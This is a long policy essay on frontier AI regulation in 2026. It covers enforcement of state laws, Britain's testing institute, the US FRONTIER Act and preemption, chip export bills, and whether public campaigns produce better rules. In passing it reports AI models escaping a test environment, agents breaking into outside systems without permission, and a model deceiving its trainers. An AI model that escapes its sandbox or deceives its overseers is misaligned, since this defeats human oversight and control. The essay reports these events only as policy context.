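Small fines can deter breaches that would save a developer little money. If a developer would save $100,000 by not publishing a report, a $1 million fine deters it once the chance of punishment exceeds 10%. Most duties in the state laws are, like this one, inexpensive to meet. The fines may therefore be large enough to make companies publish what the laws require, but far too small to stop a company that expects a large profit from breaking its own framework.

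### Orders, lawsuits and reputation

The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, which could cost the developer far more than a fine. If the imaginary developer earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, its sales there would be $6 billion a year, or $500 million a month. A one-month suspension would cost it more in sales than it had gained by skipping the test, although it would lose less in profit than in sales. SB 53 allows California's Attorney General to sue for a penalty, but not to order a withdrawal.

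The Commission might still hesitate to use this power. Doing so would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model, and President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules harm American technology companies. A developer could also respond to strict enforcement by keeping its next model out of Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024. The Commission's threat to order a model's withdrawal is most believable after a serious incident, when European governments would be under pressure to act.

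Lawsuits by victims have no $1 million limit, and a large enough attack could lead to damages above any of these fines. But victims have to show that the developer caused their losses, and by then the harm has already happened. A proven breach could also drive away customers and staff.

These pressures could explain why many companies obey weak laws. Anthropic's letter on SB 53 suggests another reason: the main developers were already doing most of what the law requires. High compliance in the first few years would therefore be poor evidence that the laws deter anyone. Better evidence would be a company following its own framework even though it wanted to break it for a large commercial gain.

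### Britain tests models but has no frontier AI law

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and runs the AI Security Institute, one of the leading government bodies for testing frontier models. Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or order a company to fix the problems it finds.

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That July, the new government used the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, to say it would seek to establish appropriate laws. It has not introduced a bill, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed none. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

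Britain's AI bill stalled at the agenda stage, and veto points can't explain much of that. A British government with a large majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants, and the House of Lords can delay most of them but not stop them. British people are also among the strongest supporters of AI regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey.

Ministers had reasons to delay AI legislation. The government wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and it has signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has also been reluctant to depart from the US position on AI, and it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Few voters seem likely to punish the government for the delay.

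One argument for the British approach is that developers may share more with a technical institute that can't punish them than with a regulator that could fine them. Voluntary access also let the institute start testing without waiting for Parliament to settle definitions that might soon be out of date. The institute's results can also inform foreign regulators with stronger powers.

According to Rost, accountability requires an outside body that can see what a company does, make the company justify itself, and impose consequences. The AI Security Institute can see some of what developers do, but it has very little power to impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices "strong" on accountability, partly because the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. If the institute found a dangerous fault in a model the day before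 its release, British ministers could ask the developer to wait, but they would have no frontier AI law to compel it to.

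## Why has the US Congress passed no law on frontier AI?

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no law that places safety duties on frontier developers, although its members had written many bills that would. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, has sponsors from both parties and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The hardest dispute has been over whether federal law should preempt state laws.

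### Congress first tried to stop the states

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes under a procedure called reconciliation. The ban came with no federal rules to replace the state ones, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the ban's main backer, Senator Ted Cruz, also voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

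President Trump then turned to executive action, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money in a federal broadband programme. A president can't cancel a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

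But a president can make state laws harder to pass or keep. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

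The White House still needed an act of Congress to override state laws outright, and in its legislative framework of March 2026 it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". People who wanted federal safety rules could therefore offer to support overriding state laws in return for duties on developers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried that bargain in June with a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have owed up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

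Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office presented the draft as a way to make the leading state rules national (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). But 203 state legislators from 42 states warned in a letter that companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge other state laws in court.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. Less than eight weeks after the bill's introduction, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of passing any AI safety bill before the midterms. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent for a short bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. A single senator can block such a request. Kennedy thought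 anything broader "would be impossible" before the election, and probably in the weeks after it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with duties that grow with the size of the developer.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
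|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

Most of California's SB 53 does not apply to a heavily funded start-up that earns too little, but the same start-up would count as large here once it had earned $50 million in three years.

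The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Loss of control and theft of a model would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt, unlike under California law. The escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment in July would probably have qualified, though the bill does not define loss of control.

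The yearly auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, as in Illinois, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for that framework. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the safeguards are good enough. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Such a referral could lead to a legal order to stop, unlike a warning from METR.

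That order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which can cover the model's development, release or use inside the company. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
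3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before then no court can suspend the restrictions, unless the company claims that the law itself is unconstitutional.

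An ordinary breach would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. The imaginary developer that gained $400 million by skipping a test would owe at most $30 million for a month-long breach, so the fine alone would not deter it. Defying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill has a serious flaw because the Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. As training became more efficient, the bill would miss a growing number of dangerous models.

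Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. ARI's complaint is slightly overstated, because any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident. But that channel would not cover an employee who knew that her company had quietly skipped a test if no incident had occurred.

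Other proposals range from much weaker to much stronger. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) compares several:

- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when they cause certain catastrophic incidents. FRONTIER's orders could come before the harm.
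- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.
- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models, and would ban software meant to bypass their safety controls.

### A ceiling or a floor

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate the people and businesses that use AI. They could apparently also ban the release of a dangerous model, since that falls outside the three areas, though a developer would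 surely challenge the ban. This preemption is much narrower than June's, but it has no expiry date.

On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill. The federal rules would now override only weaker state laws, leaving stricter ones in force. The table shows the difference, assuming the 72-hour deadline stays in the bill.

| State rule | July bill | November outline |
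|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 15 days (California) | Federal rule replaces it | Federal rule replaces it |
| Report every incident within 24 hours (invented) | State can't impose it | State can impose it |
| Protect children from harmful chatbots | State rule stands | State rule stands |

Real laws will be harder to compare. If a state required reports within 48 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident, a court might have to decide whether its law was stricter.

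The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal floor should win over Democrats who disliked the June draft, but it takes away most of what the other side was getting from the bargain, because companies would accept federal duties and still face stricter state laws. Some Republicans support duties on developers when they are combined with preemption of state laws. A summary from the Office of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, describes a proposal that would require safety protocols and incident reporting and would override state laws on managing catastrophic risk. The rewrite has therefore probably improved the bill's chances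 in the House but made the president less likely to sign it.

### What the election changed

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which will let them choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The table compares the seats that Lau and colleagues report with the votes a bill needs if every member takes part.

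| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | At least 259 | 56 |
| Republican seats | At least 173 | 44 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 218 | 51 |
| Votes to end debate | No such threshold | 60 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override a veto | Up to 31 | 11 |

Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes if they stay united, but they need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. A Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote threshold, but that would not make it easier to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that the need to survive a veto will push Congress towards light regulation, which he favours.

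Eleven Republican senators might conceivably support a frontier AI bill. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data centres' electricity costs, which is more than either threshold requires. But that was a procedural vote, and the bill places no safety duties on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from the two parties in mid-November, well short of the Republican support an override would need. Trump could also accept a bill as part of a deal, probably one with stronger preemption than Trahan now offers.

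Democrats disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper wants a select committee, and Chris Van Hollen wants a joint one with the House. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, has not taken a position.

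A chair who loses AI to another panel loses hearings, influence and credit for any law that results. The critics' better argument is that a new panel could disrupt work already under way. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Van Hollen would address this by leaving near-term bills to the existing committees. That seems sensible, but it means a new panel would do little to speed up the FRONTIER Act.

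### Why chip controls can move faster

Congress is much closer to restricting exports of AI chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker who needed to approve adding three bills to the annual defence package, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
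- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking or monitoring advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

Negotiators had not released the final package by 4 December, and Congress still had to pass it.

The defence bill is useful to sponsors of other measures because it sets military policy and pay, and Congress has passed one every year for half a century. An opponent can stop an attached measure only by voting against the whole package or getting negotiators to remove the measure. In 2025 Nvidia got an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed after leading a lobbying effort with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, says the company spent $5 million. In November 2026, though, a scandal over Nvidia's ties to China put the company on the defensive and increased support in both parties for the restrictions.

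Leaders could also attach the FRONTIER Act to a defence bill, but they would need a text they could agree on quickly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of AI Overwatch by 42 votes to 2 in January, so members had months to work on it before the scandal created an opportunity to act. Trahan's rewrite still had no public text at the end of November. Chip exports also raise no real dispute over state power, and the Commerce Department already runs a licensing system for them, whereas the FRONTIER Act would need a new federal office and a new licensed profession.

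The chip bills would restrict foreign buyers and a few suppliers, but they wouldn't require any developer to test a model. A politician worried about China can support such restrictions more easily than requirements for American AI companies. Still, chip tracking is one of the early measures that Barnett recommends.

### Reasons to oppose a federal law

Some opponents fear that Congress will write rules before anyone knows how to measure the danger. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by leaving test methods to verifiers and having the Under Secretary review the framework requirements every year. But a verifier would still have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and could cause a $10 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, since the expected loss is $10 billion,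 but fails if the chance is one in 100, since the expected loss is then $100 billion. Nobody can currently measure such small probabilities well enough to choose between those figures, a problem that incident reporting largely avoids.

Trump's main concern is competition. AP reports that he sees AI as vital to America's position in the world and as an engine of the stock market. A 45-day suspension could hurt a developer whose Chinese rivals were only weeks behind. The bill would impose the same duties on Chinese companies that sold their models in the United States, but American officials would struggle to inspect them. It would not cover Chinese companies that stayed out of the US market. These are decent reasons to keep suspensions short and rare, but they are weak objections to making companies explain how they protect their models from theft, because a Chinese developer could gain more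 from a stolen American model than from a short delay.

Companies also say that state laws are turning into a patchwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Using its own assumptions, it estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. At a December debate, the group's head, Matt Schruers, gave a real example of conflict: some laws require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

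The FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve that problem, because it leaves age checks to the states. The three state laws it would override are so similar that a developer can largely comply with all of them at once. The patchwork argument will be stronger if more states pass frontier laws and those laws begin to differ. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, said in the same debate that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states should keep matters such as child safety and fraud. But he objected to freezing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections so that states have less reason to go further.

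The power to suspend models worries people who distrust whoever would hold it. A president could use it against a company that had criticised him, and the administration has already used export controls against Anthropic's models. The bill includes some protection against this. The Secretary would have to send Congress each order within three days and could not repeat a provisional order without materially different facts. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could still act under another law by giving a different reason. A wrongful provisional order could also do a lot of damage before a court reviewed it. A 45-day suspension would cost a developer with $24 billion in yearly sales about $3 billion in sales if all its sales depended on the suspended model.

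An administration could also refuse to use the power. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who would appoint the Under Secretary. State attorneys general could sue a developer for failing to report an incident, but they could not order it to suspend a model. If a verifier warned that a model was about to cause a catastrophe and the Secretary disagreed, the company would not have to suspend it.

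## Does more public attention lead to better rules?

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors in both parties but no large group of voters demanding it. Campaigners could try to change that by making AI a bigger public issue. People who want regulation disagree about whether this would help, because attention might force Congress to act but also push it towards the wrong law.

### Build pressure or avoid attention?

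The advocate who counted members of Congress discussing loss of control thinks political will is now the main constraint. He argues that companies have not adopted well-known safety measures, so inventing more will achieve little until governments require some. In his experience, most of the officials who shape international AI policy have never had a proper conversation about catastrophic risk. He wants advocates to meet repeatedly with the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs matter most.

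He doesn't expect a disaster to persuade them by itself. He argues that an incident changes someone's mind only if it shows something they already regarded as proof of danger, they can recognise it quickly, and it points to an obvious next step. Many safety researchers once agreed that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development. When Anthropic published such a result, experts were soon debating whether it counted.

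The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that public attention could make AI policy worse. AI's effects on people's lives are indirect and hard to trace, so once voters believe that AI destroys jobs, they will blame it for unemployment that has other causes. Politicians will also attach AI to campaigns they already run, such as those against big corporations. Support for an AI bill would then depend more on the economy or the mood of the country than on whether the bill would work.

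The November votes on data centres fit this prediction quite well, because they produced limits on the buildings but no new duty to test AI models.

Leicht makes an exception for policies that can't pass without public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose work. He also accepts that public attention is good at blocking policies. Artists in Nashville and people who fear human extinction both helped defeat the ban on state AI laws without needing to agree on anything else, but they have little in common on what a law should contain. He wants experts and companies to settle the details of frontier safety rules and international treaties early and quietly, because he thinks a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good.

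An invented example shows how much depends on that last judgement. Suppose quiet work has a 20% chance of producing a precise law worth 10 units, so its expected value is 2. A public campaign raises the chance of some law to 60%, but half the time the law is clumsy:

value of the campaign = 0.6 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × value of a clumsy law)

If a clumsy law is worth 2 units, the campaign is worth 3.6 and beats quiet work. If a clumsy law does 8 units of harm, the campaign is worth only 0.6. The two strategies are equal when a clumsy law does about 3.3 units of harm. The harm Leicht has in mind is that heavy-handed rules may lead developers to keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely will more readily accept that risk.

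Supporters of regulation often object that companies will spend whatever it takes to prevent rules, so only public pressure can defeat them. Leicht calls this a rational reaction and warns companies that refusing to compromise will lead to harsher laws later. He adds that advocates of regulation are no longer poor amateurs fighting a rich industry. The network favouring stricter safeguards appears to have outspent its rival in the midterms, which supports this last point.

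Quiet bargaining has a less encouraging record. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both lost their audit requirements and most of their maximum fines while few voters were paying attention.

Leicht's proposal is also open to the objection that it is undemocratic, because it would delay the public's say on a technology that may change everyone's life. He says this objection keeps him up at night, but replies that voters elect representatives to work out solutions during their terms and can then judge the results. He would give those representatives a quiet period at least until the run-up to the next presidential election.

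That is a fair description of representative government, but it works better for decisions that voters can see and later governments can reverse. Voters in 2028 will struggle to judge whether the exemptions in a testing law were reasonable. And if Barnett is right that some developments in AI are almost impossible to undo, their votes could come too late.

The two men disagree less than their slogans suggest. The advocate mainly wants to raise awareness among officials, not the general public, and he too worries about raising awareness without offering specific proposals. Both want people to prepare policies before a crisis.

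### What moves people to act?

Two experiments tested whether messages about AI can turn concern into political action. They seem to point in opposite directions.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. They therefore saw each message about three times on average, alongside different sets of other messages.

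Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. Messages about human extinction did worst overall and were worst or second-worst in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method shows which message people prefer, but some message has to rank first even if none of them would get anyone to act. The researchers had no comparison group that saw no message, and they did not observe whether anyone signed a petition or made a phone call. Their focus groups give another reason for caution about jobs, because people worried about losing work but rarely thought of it as a political matter, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

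For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most participants read one of three statements by a fictional politician on the economic effects of automation and AI. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. The remaining 3,304 participants read no statement and served as a comparison group.

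Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions matching the statements. Among those who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how much each statement changed those figures.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
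| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement, the one closest to what campaigners say, did not reduce people's potential to mobilise, although the paper's subtitle says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". The fall that did occur came mainly from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. Perhaps hearing about benefits reassured them, or left them unsure which petition they agreed with.

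The experiment has other limits. About 43% of participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did, and the researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements people had read. When they questioned 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Reading one short text is also a weak substitute for politicisation, which normally involves months of argument between parties that voters already know. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

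The results are compatible because Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with one another, while Battiston and colleagues compared receiving a message with receiving none. A warning about jobs could be the best of 18 messages and still persuade no one to sign anything. Together, the experiments suggest that campaigners who want public support should talk about jobs and children, but neither shows that doing so will create a movement.

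Changing what people think may also require different methods from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested how well conversations with AI systems persuade people and found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour. The researchers paid participants, so people outside the study might not listen for as long.

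### What the break-ins of 2026 changed

None of these experiments tested the effect of a real crisis. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that draws attention to a problem. Such an event can open a "policy window", John Kingdon's term for a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of passing. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), Culpepper says that public opinion opens the window and a determined person pushes the policy through it. This "policy entrepreneur" has usually promoted the same solution for years.

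Events in the summer of 2026, starting with the July attack on Hugging Face, tested whether more public attention leads to better rules. By September, developers had disclosed further cases in which agents under test had reached outside systems without permission. The table compares events before and after the July attack.

| | Before | After | How much the incidents explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and protest | National campaign and London march, both in February | Employees' letter in July, researchers' warnings in September, second London march in November | Some of it |
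| Polls | 1% chose AI as the top priority in May | Under 1% chose AI or data centres in September | No visible rise in salience |
| Bills in Congress | Obernolte and Trahan's draft in June | FRONTIER Act on 23 July, outline of a rewrite on 19 November | Little of the July bill, perhaps part of the rewrite |
| Company policy | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February | Pauses in August and September, pledge on evaluators on 12 September | Most of it |

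Company policy changed fastest, and that change was clearly linked to the incidents. But the companies might well have paused even if no voter had heard about the attack.

The incidents can't explain the FRONTIER Act, because its sponsors had published a much longer version the month before. The wider incident reporting in the November outline looks like a response to the break-ins, but Democrats had just won both chambers and might have wanted a stricter bill anyway.

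Campaigning had also begun earlier. The Future of Life Institute launched a campaign of up to $8 million for AI regulation on 9 February (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). More than 300 people marched in London that month, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put the November march at "hundreds", so the incidents didn't obviously bring bigger crowds. News coverage is especially hard to attribute to any one event, because the break-ins, the employees' letter and a contested election all competed for space in the same months.

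The July break-in met two of the advocate's three conditions for a persuasive warning. People already feared that AI could hack computers, and anyone can recognise a break-in. It did not meet the third, because there was no obvious next step. Proposals in Congress ranged from a "kill switch" to a complete ban on superintelligence.

Members had worked on the chip bills for months before the Nvidia scandal, so the bills' progress suggests that preparation matters more than the size of the shock. But the bills were also easier to agree on than safety duties.

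Search data from the previous year suggest that the public pays more attention to a different kind of incident. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the Bletchley summit and the public statements on extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Parents may be much less worried than officials about an agent breaking into a technology company.

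### The nuclear freeze

Some activists who want to stop AI development aren't waiting for another incident. They have taken the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as their model, Rothman (2026) reports in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

The movement began in 1980, when the defence analyst Randall Forsberg published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, adapted from a book by Garrison Lovely that urges a similar campaign on AI, tells what happened next:

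- **1980:** Voters in three Massachusetts state Senate districts considered a freeze proposal, and 59% approved it in areas that Ronald Reagan carried.
- **1982:** About a million people marched to Central Park in New York. Local votes on the freeze eventually covered roughly a third of the national electorate and passed almost everywhere.
- **1983:** The House of Representatives passed a symbolic resolution by 278 votes to 149. In December, 24% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, nearly four times the figure in July.
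- **1984:** Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, endorsed a freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan.

The two governments never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987, seven years after Forsberg's call, they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Later agreements helped cut both arsenals by more than 80%. The Nation cites the historian Henry Maar, who credits public pressure with making the peace of the late 1980s possible. Reagan also changed his tone, telling protesters "I'm with you" in April 1982, although his administration was privately alarmed by them.

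But the treaties also required a Soviet leader willing to make large concessions, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not take office until 1985. Negotiators had to write precise terms, which protesters could not do for them. Rothman quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Critics at the time feared that it would preserve Soviet advantages and leave Moscow with no reason to bargain. The freeze movement probably made arms control more attractive to Reagan, but no one can say how much he would have done without it.

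The December 1983 poll also shows how briefly public attention can last. It began days after about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Less than a year later, Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election in a landslide. Randy Kehler, who organised the first freeze ballot measure, came to regret allying with politicians who had joined mainly because they disliked Reagan. Leicht warns that the same could happen with AI.

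The nuclear freeze movement also counts against the claim that warnings of extinction don't mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still within living memory in 1983, so viewers could imagine what a nuclear war would be like. People don't yet have a comparable image of an AI catastrophe.

Irreplaceable, an American campaign that demands a freeze on AI, launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of climate groups. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October and listed 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United and the Women's March. The campaign's *Our Plan* proposes building support in 2026, forming a coalition in 2027, pressing candidates in 2028, passing a federal law in 2029 and having binding rules by 1 January 2030. That would take less than half the time between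 Forsberg's call and the 1987 treaty, though a domestic law doesn't need a foreign government's consent.

The campaign has copied Forsberg's short slogan more closely than her strategy. She proposed one specific measure and expected people of all parties to support it. Irreplaceable plans to bring together anger about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children, and many of its partners are progressive groups. This may attract far more people than a campaign about testing models would, but it could also make the freeze look like a Democratic cause. Legislators also can't tell from "Freeze AI Now" whether to stop training, releases or construction.

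Critics also question whether the movement is as spontaneous as it looks. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article in the cryptocurrency press, reports that Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week and hasn't named its donors. Most large campaigns pay some staff, so the failure to name donors is the stronger criticism, especially because Irreplaceable attacks the influence of money.

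### From a data scandal to a privacy law

Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee are more hopeful about public anger. Their book *Billionaire Backlash* argues that corporate scandals can overcome the usual advantages of big business. In a scandal, everyone hears the same simple story at the same time, so people who vaguely distrusted an industry discover that others do too. In Culpepper and Lee's survey experiments, people who read news reports of a real scandal became more supportive of regulating companies. Lee told Grossmann he was surprised that stories about individual victims worked no better than a plain account of what the company had done.

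Public attention helped produce California's privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, was already collecting signatures for a public vote on data privacy when news broke in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Legislators realised that voters would now approve his measure, so they passed a privacy law themselves that year, partly because they could amend their own law later.

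Technology companies immediately tried to weaken the law. Mactaggart responded with a second ballot measure, more than 50 pages long, which legislators could amend only to strengthen it. About 56% of voters approved it in 2020. According to Culpepper, companies then turned to other states, and Amazon drafted the weaker law that Virginia adopted. Congress still has not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

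Public pressure won a strong state law within months of the scandal and protected it two years later. This also took Mactaggart's money and patience, a text he had written in advance, and a state constitution that lets citizens put laws to a vote. The case fits poorly with Leicht's argument, because a great deal of attention produced a long and technical law. Voters didn't have to work out the details, since Mactaggart had already done so. Culpepper likewise told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that he and Lee see popular anger as a way to discipline politicians and expect others to supply the policy detail.

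Companies can also keep lobbying after public attention fades. In 2010, Senate hearings revealed emails in which Goldman Sachs staff disparaged investments they were selling to clients. Republican resistance to the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill, already before Congress, collapsed within days. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of the law. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed five years later.

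Culpepper and Lee chose their cases to show what is possible, and Lee concedes that the average effect of all scandals might be small. Some of the cases in which scandal failed to build broad support for regulation look relevant to AI. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, left-leaning media blamed weak regulation and right-leaning media blamed a dishonest founder who had given money to Democrats. Americans agreed that he was guilty but not on what to do. In another experiment, reading about what the oil company Exxon had long known about climate change made Democrats want more regulation but did not change Republicans' views, because the parties had already taken sides.

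In April 2026, Culpepper predicted that a major AI failure would bring "big AI regulation". The July break-ins may have been too small to count as one, or the law may take longer. But American opinion on AI has begun to divide by party, and if that gap widens, even a much larger incident might persuade only one party.

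## Which mechanisms could turn agreement into enforceable rules?

People who want binding rules on frontier AI can write them in advance, as Alastair Mactaggart did for privacy. Other industries already use most of the rule designs these people might choose, so there is some evidence on how well the designs work.

### Safety frameworks with a legal minimum

The state laws on frontier AI require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but let them decide most of what the frameworks contain. A regulator could set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Companies would still write them, so legislators wouldn't need to understand every safeguard, but a company could no longer drop an important promise because a competitor had caught up.

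Many frameworks already rely on "if-then commitments", which set out how a developer will respond if a model reaches a given level of capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or said they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. So companies sometimes report unwelcome results under rules they wrote themselves.

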